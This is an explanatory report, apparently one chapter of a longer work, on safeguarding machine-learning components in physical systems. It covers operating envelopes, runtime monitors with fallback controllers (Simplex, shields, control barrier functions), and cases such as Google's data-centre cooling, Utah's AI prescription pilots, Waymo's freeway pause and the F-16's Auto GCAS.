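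*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) describes a guardian that protected against one kind of error but not another. In simulations of a railway yard, the guardian accepted the network's detections only at positions where a map showed a signal. This was effective against detections of signals that did not exist. But when the network missed a real signal, the train could still run past it, and the likelihood of a dangerous situation remained high. The hazard list therefore needs a separate entry for "no output", because a rule that rejects wrong detections cannot catch missing ones.

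A second neural network might improve the guardian's perception, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps AI out of the guards in its example, because they need more assurance than the component they check. Kroll and Berzins add that even a strong claim that all behaviour within certain bounds is safe depends on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

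The battery meets the condition well for overcharging, since a voltage sensor on each cell shows when charging has to stop. It meets the condition less well for lithium deposits, which can build up over many charges that were each slightly too cold or too fast. Ordinary voltage and temperature readings may look normal until a cell short-circuits. The guardian can detect the conditions that cause deposits, but it cannot measure how much damage a cell already has. Engineers therefore have to set the limit on cold charging cautiously enough for a worn cell, and accept that the guardian will sometimes block a charge that a new cell could have taken safely.

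## Restrict where the component operates and what it may command

An operating envelope limits both the commands a component may issue and the conditions in which it may issue them. For example, a rule that a neural network may not charge battery cells below freezing restricts a command, charging, under a condition, the cold. Engineers separate the two kinds of limit because they enforce them differently. To enforce a limit on commands, a small program compares the network's output with a rule. To enforce a limit on conditions, the system must also measure the outside world well enough to determine when the rule applies.

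### Limits on commands

The simplest limit is a maximum value. In the battery example, a few lines of conventional code between the network and the power converter can keep the current between −200 and +200 amperes. The engineer still has to decide what the code does with a demand for 900 amperes. Rejecting the command is usually safer than passing on 200, the nearest permitted value, because a demand that far out of range probably means that the network has malfunctioned, and full power is then a poor guess at what the battery needs.

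A limit on the rate of change restricts how far each command may differ from the last. If *u*ₖ is the current in second *k*, the rule is |*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁| ≤ *r*. With *r* at 20 amperes, a network that outputs +200 and −200 in alternate seconds moves the real current by only 20 amperes each time. The limit also means the container needs ten seconds to go from rest to full power, which makes it less useful when a power station fails and the grid needs electricity at once. The rule needs an exception for reductions towards zero, or it would delay an emergency stop.

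Neither rule prevents a long series of commands that are each acceptable but harmful in total. To reduce this risk, engineers can limit the total over a period. A drug pump, for example, might have a maximum for each dose and another for the whole day.

When the component outputs a choice rather than a quantity, engineers can write a fixed list of permitted actions. The software then discards any output not on the list.

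All these checks have to be outside the network, because nobody can show that a network trained to stay below 200 amperes always will. The checks also reduce performance whenever they block the best action. For example, Boeing gave up some of the 787 battery's capacity when it narrowed the battery's charge range.

### Limits on conditions

A command can satisfy every numerical limit and still be wrong for the situation. Designers therefore also restrict the situations in which the component may operate, by place, weather, time of day or, in medicine, patient group. How well such a restriction works depends on how accurately the system can measure the condition.

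Location is the easiest condition to measure for an aircraft. In Bloomfield and Rushby's drone example, the airspace boundary is called a *geofence*, and conventional navigation and guidance can enforce it by overriding the network. They say similar "virtual cages" can guard many robots.

The override has to begin before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose the drone flies straight at it at speed *v*, the guidance system takes *t* seconds to respond, the drone then slows at a rate *a*, and the position may be wrong by a distance *e*. The drone needs a margin of

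*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with half a second's delay, braking at 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, needs a margin of 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. In a square block of airspace one kilometre wide, the network would have free use of only an inner square 870 metres wide, or 76 percent of the area. Limiting the drone to 10 metres per second reduces the margin to 22.5 metres and raises the usable area to 91 percent. A limit on commands can therefore reduce the area lost to the margin, though the drone takes longer to get anywhere. A designer would add more margin for wind.

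The geofence protects only what is outside it. If people or other aircraft may enter the block, the drone needs another safeguard to protect them, and that safeguard may need sensors to detect them.

Engineers can sometimes redesign the whole system so that an easy measurement is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which has to recognise cars and pedestrians on a public road but no longer needs sophisticated AI perception if it runs on its own isolated track. But the operator has to pay for the track, and passengers can travel only where it goes.

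Self-driving cars on public roads don't have that option, and a single simple guard suits them badly. Emergency braking that works in slow traffic doesn't detect obstacles far enough ahead for a highway. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest *micro-ODDs*, operational design domains so small that one simple guard fits each of them. In traffic, the guard could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could use longer-range cameras with conventional image processing and reduce the speed early. A separate detector recognises which domain the car is in and selects the matching guard. The car should then brake less abruptly and raise fewer false alarms than with one guard for everything.

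This arrangement doesn't necessarily limit where the car may go, so its main drawback is complexity. Engineers have to build and verify several guards and the detector that chooses between them. If the detector selects the traffic guard on a highway, the safeguard will react too late. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the detector's task fairly simple and think it might not need AI. That seems reasonable for telling a highway from a city street, which can be done with a map, but less so for domains that depend on the weather or other drivers' behavior.

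### How much a restriction reduces failures

A component's overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of the share of time it spends in each condition multiplied by its failure rate there:

λ = *p*₁λ₁ + *p*₂λ₂ + … + *p*ₙλₙ

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) weights individual inputs by how often they occur. A small restriction can therefore have a large effect. Excluding a rare condition with a very high failure rate removes many failures but little operating time.

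Take an imaginary fleet of self-driving delivery vans that plans to drive a million hours and meets fog in 5 percent of them:

| Condition | Share of time | Failures per million hours in that condition | Failures in a million planned hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5% | 120 | 6 |
| Clear | 95% | 4.2 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | | 10 |

Fog accounts for 60 percent of the failures. If the vans never drove in fog, the fleet would lose 50,000 hours of work and have four failures instead of ten.

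But the vans can avoid fog only if they detect it. If the detector misses one case in five, the restriction prevents 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent of the failures instead of 60 percent, and 5.2 remain. Because the fleet now drives only 960,000 hours, the rate falls from 10 to 5.4 failures per million hours, a 46 percent reduction.

The figure of 48 percent also holds only if the fog the detector misses is as dangerous as the fog it catches. If it misses mostly thin fog, in which the vans drive fairly well, the restriction removes more failures. But if the detector uses the same camera as the driving network, it may miss the scenes that the network misreads. If the missed fifth of foggy hours contains half of the fog failures, the restriction removes only 30 percent. Engineers should therefore measure the share of *failures* that fall in the detected periods, as well as the share of foggy hours. Burton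 uses a similar measure called diagnostic coverage, the proportion of a model's errors that safeguards catch during operation, and asks for a separate value for each type of error.

The time shares are uncertain too. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in a setting as complex as traffic, so any calculated failure rate is an approximation. The restriction also makes the fleet less sensitive to a wrong guess about the weather. If fog were twice as common next winter, failures would rise from 10 to nearly 16 in the unrestricted fleet, but from 5.2 to 6.2 in a fleet restricted using the imperfect detector.

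False alarms add to the hours lost. If the detector also stops the vans in 2 percent of clear hours, the fleet loses 59,000 hours in all. A more sensitive setting might miss only one foggy hour in twenty but stop the vans in 10 percent of clear hours, which would bring the total to 142,500 hours. That setting would prevent about 1.2 more failures but lose 83,500 more hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

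### When detecting the boundary needs machine learning

The fog detector illustrates the main weakness of operating envelopes. Bloomfield and Rushby require strong evidence that the system can detect when it is inside its permitted domain. For many conditions, the only practical detector is another neural network, which leaves engineers with a smaller version of the original problem.

The National Academies describe a driving system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a freeway. Computer vision checks for fog or rain in this example, and if it relies on machine learning, it will make errors that could threaten safety.

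To train a detector of this kind, engineers collect examples that "surround" the domain, covering all the ways the system could leave it. They choose a setting that catches essentially all departures with a tolerable number of false alarms. The National Academies consider such a detector easier to test than a novelty detector, particularly if independent teams specify and collect the test data. But its measured error rate is valid only if the tests represent the departures that will occur in use.

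Even within its domain, a car can meet something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle on an ordinary freeway on a sunny day, and its training may be of no use. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of known objects. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If the new object differs in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it just like something familiar, in which case the detector will miss it.

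More data helps only to a limited degree. Once engineers have examples of a new object, they will usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can hold some examples back for testing, but these measure only how well the detector finds the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody has already anticipated. The National Academies conclude that the assumptions behind both kinds of detector cannot be checked before deployment.

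This objection is decisive against a safety case that depends on a learned detector catching every exit, but the detector is still useful. In the fog example, a detector that fails one time in five still prevents nearly half of the failures, though the designer shouldn't take credit for preventing the rest.

**Simple measurable limits** avoid part of the problem. A clock and a position are enough to calculate whether the sun is up. A thermometer can rule out ice on a warm day. An instrument that measures how strongly the air scatters light can estimate visibility without image recognition. These instruments can also fail, but engineers know how they fail and can calibrate them.

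A simple limit usually rules out safe conditions along with dangerous ones. If fog forms mainly before nine in the morning, a fleet can keep its vans parked until nine. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also keeps the vans parked on clear mornings and does nothing about fog at noon. Some conditions have no good simple substitute, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, which a clock or thermometer can't detect.

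**Wide margins** help when the system detects an object but cannot identify it. The National Academies recommend giving a very large margin of safety to a novel object that looks capable of moving. On a narrow street, this may leave a self-driving car without enough room to pass, so it has to wait.

**Lower speed** gives the system more time. In another of the National Academies' examples, a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, so it should slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognisable. At 30 metres per second, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. That leaves a third of a second to identify the object before the car must brake. At 15 metres per second it needs only 26 metres to stop, which leaves nearly five seconds. Burton also lists lower speeds in certain weather as a way to reduce both the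 occurrence and the impact of some errors.

A car that slows down when its network is uncertain needs a measure of that uncertainty. The National Academies ask for *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that when a component assigns 99 percent probability to its answers, 99 percent of them are correct. But engineers calibrate these probabilities on data that should resemble real use, and the resemblance is weakest outside the operating envelope. If the network assigns high probability to a wrong answer, the car will not slow down. A fixed speed limit for night or rain does not depend on the network's confidence, but it delays every journey in those conditions, including those that would have gone well without it.

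### Starting with a narrow envelope

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early example from industry. In its data centres, Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings, which people then carried out, and later to control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and chose among the rest.

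Google then checked each chosen action twice. The first check compared it with safety constraints that the data centre's operators had written. Once the instruction arrived from the cloud, the local control system verified it against its own constraints. This second check did not depend on the cloud software working correctly. Both checks could still let through a bad action if the operators had set a limit wrongly.

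Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of operation than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this sacrificed some energy savings but do not say how much. Cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30 percent better nine months later, which shows that a restricted system can still be very useful. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data, and they planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. Cooling suits this approach unusually well because temperatures are easy to measure and a decision every five minutes leaves time for checks.

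Regulators in Utah applied both kinds of limit to medicine in October 2026. Under a one-year pilot that excludes oral drugs, the company Nolla Health may let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that it can select only from preapproved treatment pathways.

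The pilot is limited to adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne. Software can enforce the list of drugs exactly, and an identity check can establish age, but severity is harder to establish. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app analyses photographs of the face to produce an "acne severity score", and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor. If that score decides who is referred, the boundary of the envelope depends on the kind of learned judgement it is supposed to restrain.

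The drug list limits the damage when the score is wrong. A patient with severe acne might get a cream that does too little, but the system cannot prescribe a powerful oral drug by mistake. Creams can still cause reactions, and the patient may lose time before seeing a doctor.

Utah's pilot also limits how many people the AI can affect before anyone checks its work. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which extends to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company promises two doctors for each prescription in the first stage, reviews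 at least weekly in the second, and a 10 percent sample each month in the third.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but the numbers of patients are small. If 100 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be up to 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence by the 3/*n* rule. With 500 patients, it could still be up to 0.6 percent. The safety argument therefore depends more on the choice of low-risk drugs than on the early results.

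Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use the legal exemption for any service outside its proposal, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the startup Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, but not for painkillers, injectables or drugs for attention deficit disorder. That list is much longer, but a human doctor must have written the original prescription.

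Both restrictions reduce the benefit. Nolla's AI cannot help people with severe acne, who may need a dermatologist most. It also saves doctors little work as long as they must approve every prescription in advance. Doctronic's patients still have to see a doctor to begin treatment.

### Narrowing the envelope while engineers fix a fault

Operators can also shrink a component's operating envelope after deployment. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this in November 2026 after a problem with freeway construction zones.

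Waymo was already recalling nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June to fix their software, after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had passed ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Five months later the cars still had trouble with construction zones, and also with emergency vehicles. California regulators barred them from the state's freeways on 17 November, as the local outlet Focal News reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). By 20 November Waymo had paused freeway driving throughout the United States, according to Anderson's *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (2026).

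A ban on all freeways is much broader than the fault. But a narrower ban on construction zones would rely on the cars recognising those zones, which they had failed to do. Maps already identify freeways, so route-planning software can avoid them without recognising anything. The freeway ban works less well for emergency vehicles, which can appear on any street. It mainly ensures that a car is travelling more slowly when it meets one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco had already reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

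Bloomfield and Rushby also describe freeways as an easier setting for self-driving than city streets. Freeways are often easier in ordinary traffic, which all moves in one direction, but Waymo's trouble came from exceptions to that pattern. An operating envelope based on average difficulty can include the places where rare failures are worst.

In the same week, a storm exposed the other difficulty, which is noticing in time that a component has left its permitted conditions. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service there only after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A rule based on the rainfall forecast could have stopped the service earlier, but it would also have cancelled rides on days when the streets stayed dry. Stopping earlier also gives the operator more options for what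 the cars do next.

Banning cars from the freeway may shift their trips to city streets. If a 20-minute freeway trip becomes a 35-minute trip through the city, the ban reduces the number of failures only if the failure rate per minute on the freeway is more than 1.75 times the rate on the streets. Freeway crashes happen at higher speed, so the ban may reduce harm even when it does not reduce failures. An operator who counts only the freeway failures avoided will overestimate the benefit, because some of the risk has moved to the streets.

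## Monitor the component and hand over to a simpler controller

A self-driving car can steer toward a wall even on a permitted road in clear weather. To handle errors inside the operating envelope, engineers add a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to work in the 1990s on trying out new control software on safety-critical machines. Sensors measure the state of the machine, and then four parts act in turn:

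1. The opaque controller, such as a neural network, computes a command.
2. The fallback controller computes its own command, so that one is always ready.
3. The runtime monitor determines whether the fallback controller could still rescue the system if the opaque controller stayed in charge a little longer.
4. The switch sends one of the two commands to the motors or brakes.

The cycle then starts again with new measurements.

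Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch, but not the network that acts as the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this verification gets no harder when the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the network changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the network.

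### When to switch

A monitor that waits until something unsafe has happened is too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the system in recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe. The switching rule is:

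*Leave the AI in charge only if, whatever it commands until the next check, the system will still be in a recoverable state.*

The monitor allows for any command the network could give, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. The monitor needs only the machine's physical limits.

Suppose a car is driving towards an obstacle at speed *v* = 10 m/s. The monitor checks every *t* = 0.2 seconds, the car can accelerate by at most *a* = 2 m/s², and the fallback controller brakes at *b* = 5 m/s². In the worst case, the AI accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The car then covers *vt* + *at*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*, from which it still has to stop. The required distance is

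*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) = 2 + 0.04 + 10.82 ≈ 12.9 m.

If the obstacle is any closer, the fallback controller has to brake now.

A simpler monitor might only check whether the car could stop from its current speed, which takes *v*²/(2*b*) = 10 metres. Suppose the obstacle is 10.1 metres away, so the monitor leaves the AI in control. After 0.2 seconds of full acceleration, the car is 8.1 metres from the obstacle and needs 10.8 metres to stop. Braking from there, it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s, even though both the monitor and the brakes worked as designed.

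More frequent checks let the AI work closer to obstacles. The required distance would be 25.4 metres with one check per second and 10.7 metres with twenty. The formula also assumes that the brakes respond at once and that the road is dry. A half-second delay in the brakes would add about 5 metres. If ice cut the braking to 1 m/s², the car would need 56 metres, and a monitor still set for 5 m/s² would switch much too late. The reliability of the monitor's rule therefore depends on how accurate its figures for the fallback controller are.

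NASA researchers have proved rules of this kind with a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, from *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* by Slagel, White and colleagues, a drone controlled by a black box follows another drone and must never come too close. The proof revealed that the time between the monitor's checks must not exceed the time the drone needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

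For a more complicated machine, engineers have two ways to determine which states are recoverable. They can calculate all of them in advance, which makes each check quick, but the calculation becomes intractable when the state has many variables. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every check to test whether it ends safely. This works for more machines, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

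The designer also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If control returns to the AI as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*. This wears out equipment and can make the machine unstable. Designers usually prevent it by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. Some systems return control only when a person approves it.

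### Blocking or adjusting a command

A full switch is abrupt, and passengers would dislike a car whose only safeguard is maximum braking. Engineers can instead remove the dangerous options and let the AI choose among the rest, or alter its command just enough to make it safe.

A *shield* removes dangerous options. It suits a component that picks from a list of actions, such as accelerate, keep speed or brake. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from a simplified model of the world that gives the probability of each result of each action. For every state and action, a program calculates the risk of an accident within a set number of steps, assuming the system takes the safest available action from then on. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the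 shield permits only the least risky one.

In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, where even braking would not prevent a collision. The shield therefore blocks "keep speed" at position 3 and permits braking.

Shields are usually large tables of states and permitted actions, so they can be almost as hard to understand as the network. Rieder and colleagues give human readers small decision trees instead of the table, to show why the shield blocked an action. A shield's opacity is less serious than a network's, because engineers can derive every entry in the table from the model. However, the shield doesn't account for hazards that the model leaves out.

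A *control barrier function* suits a component that outputs a number, such as an acceleration. Engineers choose a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is positive inside the set of states they want to protect and zero at its edge. They then permit a command *u* only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The quantity *h* measures how much safety margin is left. The inequality lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI wanted, by minimising the squared difference ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖². A command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

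For the car, a suitable function is *h* = 2*bd* − *v*², which is zero when the car can only just stop before the obstacle. With α(*h*) = *h* per second, the inequality becomes *u* ≤ *h*/(2*v*) − *b*. At 10 m/s, the filter would set these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|
| 24 m | +2 m/s² (the car's maximum) |
| 20 m | 0 |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
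| 10 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The Simplex monitor would not restrict the AI until 12.9 metres and would then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function starts to restrict the AI at 24 metres but brakes gradually. Doubling α would delay the first restriction to 17 metres and make the braking more sudden. The inequality assumes continuous control, so a filter that runs only every 0.2 seconds also needs extra distance.

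Finding *h* took one line for the car, but Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large enough safe set as the key challenge of the method. The machine must also be physically able to satisfy the inequality from every state in the set, or the filter will at some point have no permitted command to choose.

### When no verified fallback exists

Braking is an easy fallback to verify. But if fifteen aircraft are converging on one point, no simple manoeuvre is obviously safe for all of them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. Their system checks each plan during operation instead:

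1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. Another controller, which may also be a neural network, proposes a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere permanently safe, such as stopped at the roadside.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it already has.

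The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. Both controllers can therefore be wrong at any time without causing an accident. The safety proof depends on the decision module working correctly and on an accurate model of the machine. It also requires a safe initial plan and a way to recognise that a plan's ending is permanently safe.

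Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

Their other simulation had F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The planning controller consisted of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart and, in a test with fifteen, kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

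The design can also interfere less than a cautious controller. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft so far off course that they stayed at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them fly straighter and come as close as 1,600 feet.

These results show that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, but the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the model predicted. A gust of wind would erase a margin of half a foot, although the limit of 1,500 feet is itself three times the standard distance for a near collision. Accounting for uncertainty requires calculating every state the system might reach. This calculation took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple motion, but Mehmood and colleagues call it intractable for large systems with complicated motion, such as the aircraft.

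Even without uncertainty, the simulation is too slow on a laptop, where it ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. The aircraft need nearly a minute to reach the centre of the largest circle, so simulating all fifteen for that long would take about 15 seconds, but the system makes a decision every two seconds. Faster computers and parallel simulation would help. If the checks often finished late, the group would stay safe but would keep following old plans instead of the AI.

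### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the ordinary Simplex architecture into two real machines. Both used a *hypervisor*, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, to separate the neural network from the monitor and fallback controller. These safeguards should therefore keep running if the neural network's part of the computer crashes or suffers a cyberattack.

The smaller machine was a pendulum that a motorised arm had to balance upright. A network with 128 hidden neurons controlled it, with a conventional linear controller as the fallback. The machine's state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers estimated the recoverable states as those with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *P* is a matrix they calculated from the behaviour of the fallback controller. The index *x*ᵀ*Px* is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated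 region. The fallback controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network once it was below 0.1. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the monitor switched controllers in time and the pendulum recovered.

The experiment did not fully follow the switching rule. Because computing time was limited, the monitor checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict where the next command might take it. A bad command could therefore have moved the pendulum beyond the fallback controller's ability to recover it before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say that this never happened, partly because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, but that designers should account for the possibility. On a machine that could hurt someone, it would be wise to add the prediction or switch at a lower index.

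The timing was also tight. The network had to produce an output every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest output in the tests took 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor does check for late outputs, so it can treat a slow network as a failed one.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used only lidar distances ahead and to each side. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person released it. The rover stopped in time when the researchers sent it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the rover's speed, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

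Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms, but they had kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. They considered these zones sufficient because the network normally drives the rover at no more than 1 m/s. The network and the monitor also used the same lidar, so a faulty lidar could give both bad data. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

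### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the same architecture, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery manoeuvre, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

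In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who turn it off, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make them do so.

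In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel unnecessary. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. At 400 knots, that is about 300 metres of flight.

Auto GCAS is also designed not to act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting system has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98 percent. If that means it works in 98 of every 100 emergencies, it is an excellent backup for a trained pilot who rarely needs it, but it would be a poor sole safeguard for a network that needed it every week.

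### A standard for drones

Engineers who want to use this architecture in an unmanned aircraft can follow *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM. The architecture in F3269 has a safety monitor, a switch, one or more *recovery functions* (fallback controllers), and an *input manager* that checks data before the monitor and recovery functions use it. F3269 gives ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot as worked examples.

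The designer must calculate the conditions in which the arrangement works. These are the overlap, *D*_M ∩ *D*_R, between the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour (*D*_M) and the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe (*D*_R). The aircraft may rely on the system only in this overlap. For example, if a drone's monitor works in strong wind but its recovery function doesn't, the drone has no coverage in strong wind.

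F3269 also distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the car example, the obstacle is the limit and 12.9 metres is the threshold. The gap between them has to allow for every delay, including the time to detect the problem, choose a recovery function, start it and complete the manoeuvre.

An aircraft with several monitors needs a rule for conflicts between them. Suppose a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the drone might avoid the ground by flying out of its airspace. A combined controller could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but such a controller costs more and takes longer to develop.

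F3269 appeals to developers because they can update the AI after certification without repeating most of the work. But ASTM warns them not to use the architecture to make up for a badly designed component. The standard leaves the acceptable rate of false alarms and the required level of assurance to each project, so following it does not by itself show that an aircraft is safe enough. It also does not establish whether the state that a recovery function reaches is safe.

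The input manager has to turn unverified data into data that the monitor can rely on, by checking ranges, timing and agreement with other measurements. These checks would catch a compass reading of 400 degrees, but they may miss the error when a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, because "no obstacle" is an ordinary reading.

### When the monitor depends on AI perception

This is the main objection to monitors for machines that move among people. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if verified guards can enforce its safety without using AI to perceive the world or choose actions. A drone confined to a block of airspace is one example. Auto GCAS comes close, because mountains don't move and it can rely on a map of them. A system is *unassuredly guarded* if its guard depends on AI, usually for perception. Most designs for self-driving cars are of this kind.

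The car's switching formula is correct, but it depends on an accurate distance to the obstacle. Suppose the perception network misses a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and reports only a parked car at 60 metres. The monitor compares 60 metres with 12.9 metres and leaves the AI in control, and the car hits the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of published safety functions such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which checks a car's planned actions but relies on the same picture of the road as the driving system.

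Designers can give the monitor its own sensors, or at least separately developed perception software, so that a hazard goes undetected only if the monitor and the AI component both miss it. This should improve safety, but nobody can show that the two fail independently. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and both systems may get them wrong. A monitor designed to be cautious must treat an obstacle as real if either system reports one, so it reacts to false alarms from both.

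The monitor can also use a simpler picture of the world than the driving system, which has to tell cyclists from pedestrians to predict where they will go. It can treat everything as an unidentified object with a wide "safety box" around it, so labels that keep changing, as they did in the Uber crash, would not affect it. But it would also react to objects that the car could safely drive over, such as an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that a simpler picture is more trustworthy, but say that this is hard to demonstrate.

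The option that relies least on AI is emergency braking with conventional software, but collisions ahead are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which current emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also consider the view that this variety hardly matters because the only last-second responses are to brake or swerve. That is reasonable for choosing a response, but the guard still has to detect the danger in time.

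False alarms add up quickly. A monitor that checks five times a second makes 18,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million is a false alarm, the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 56 hours of driving, and the driver behind may not be ready for it. The monitor also affects ordinary driving, because the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brakes.

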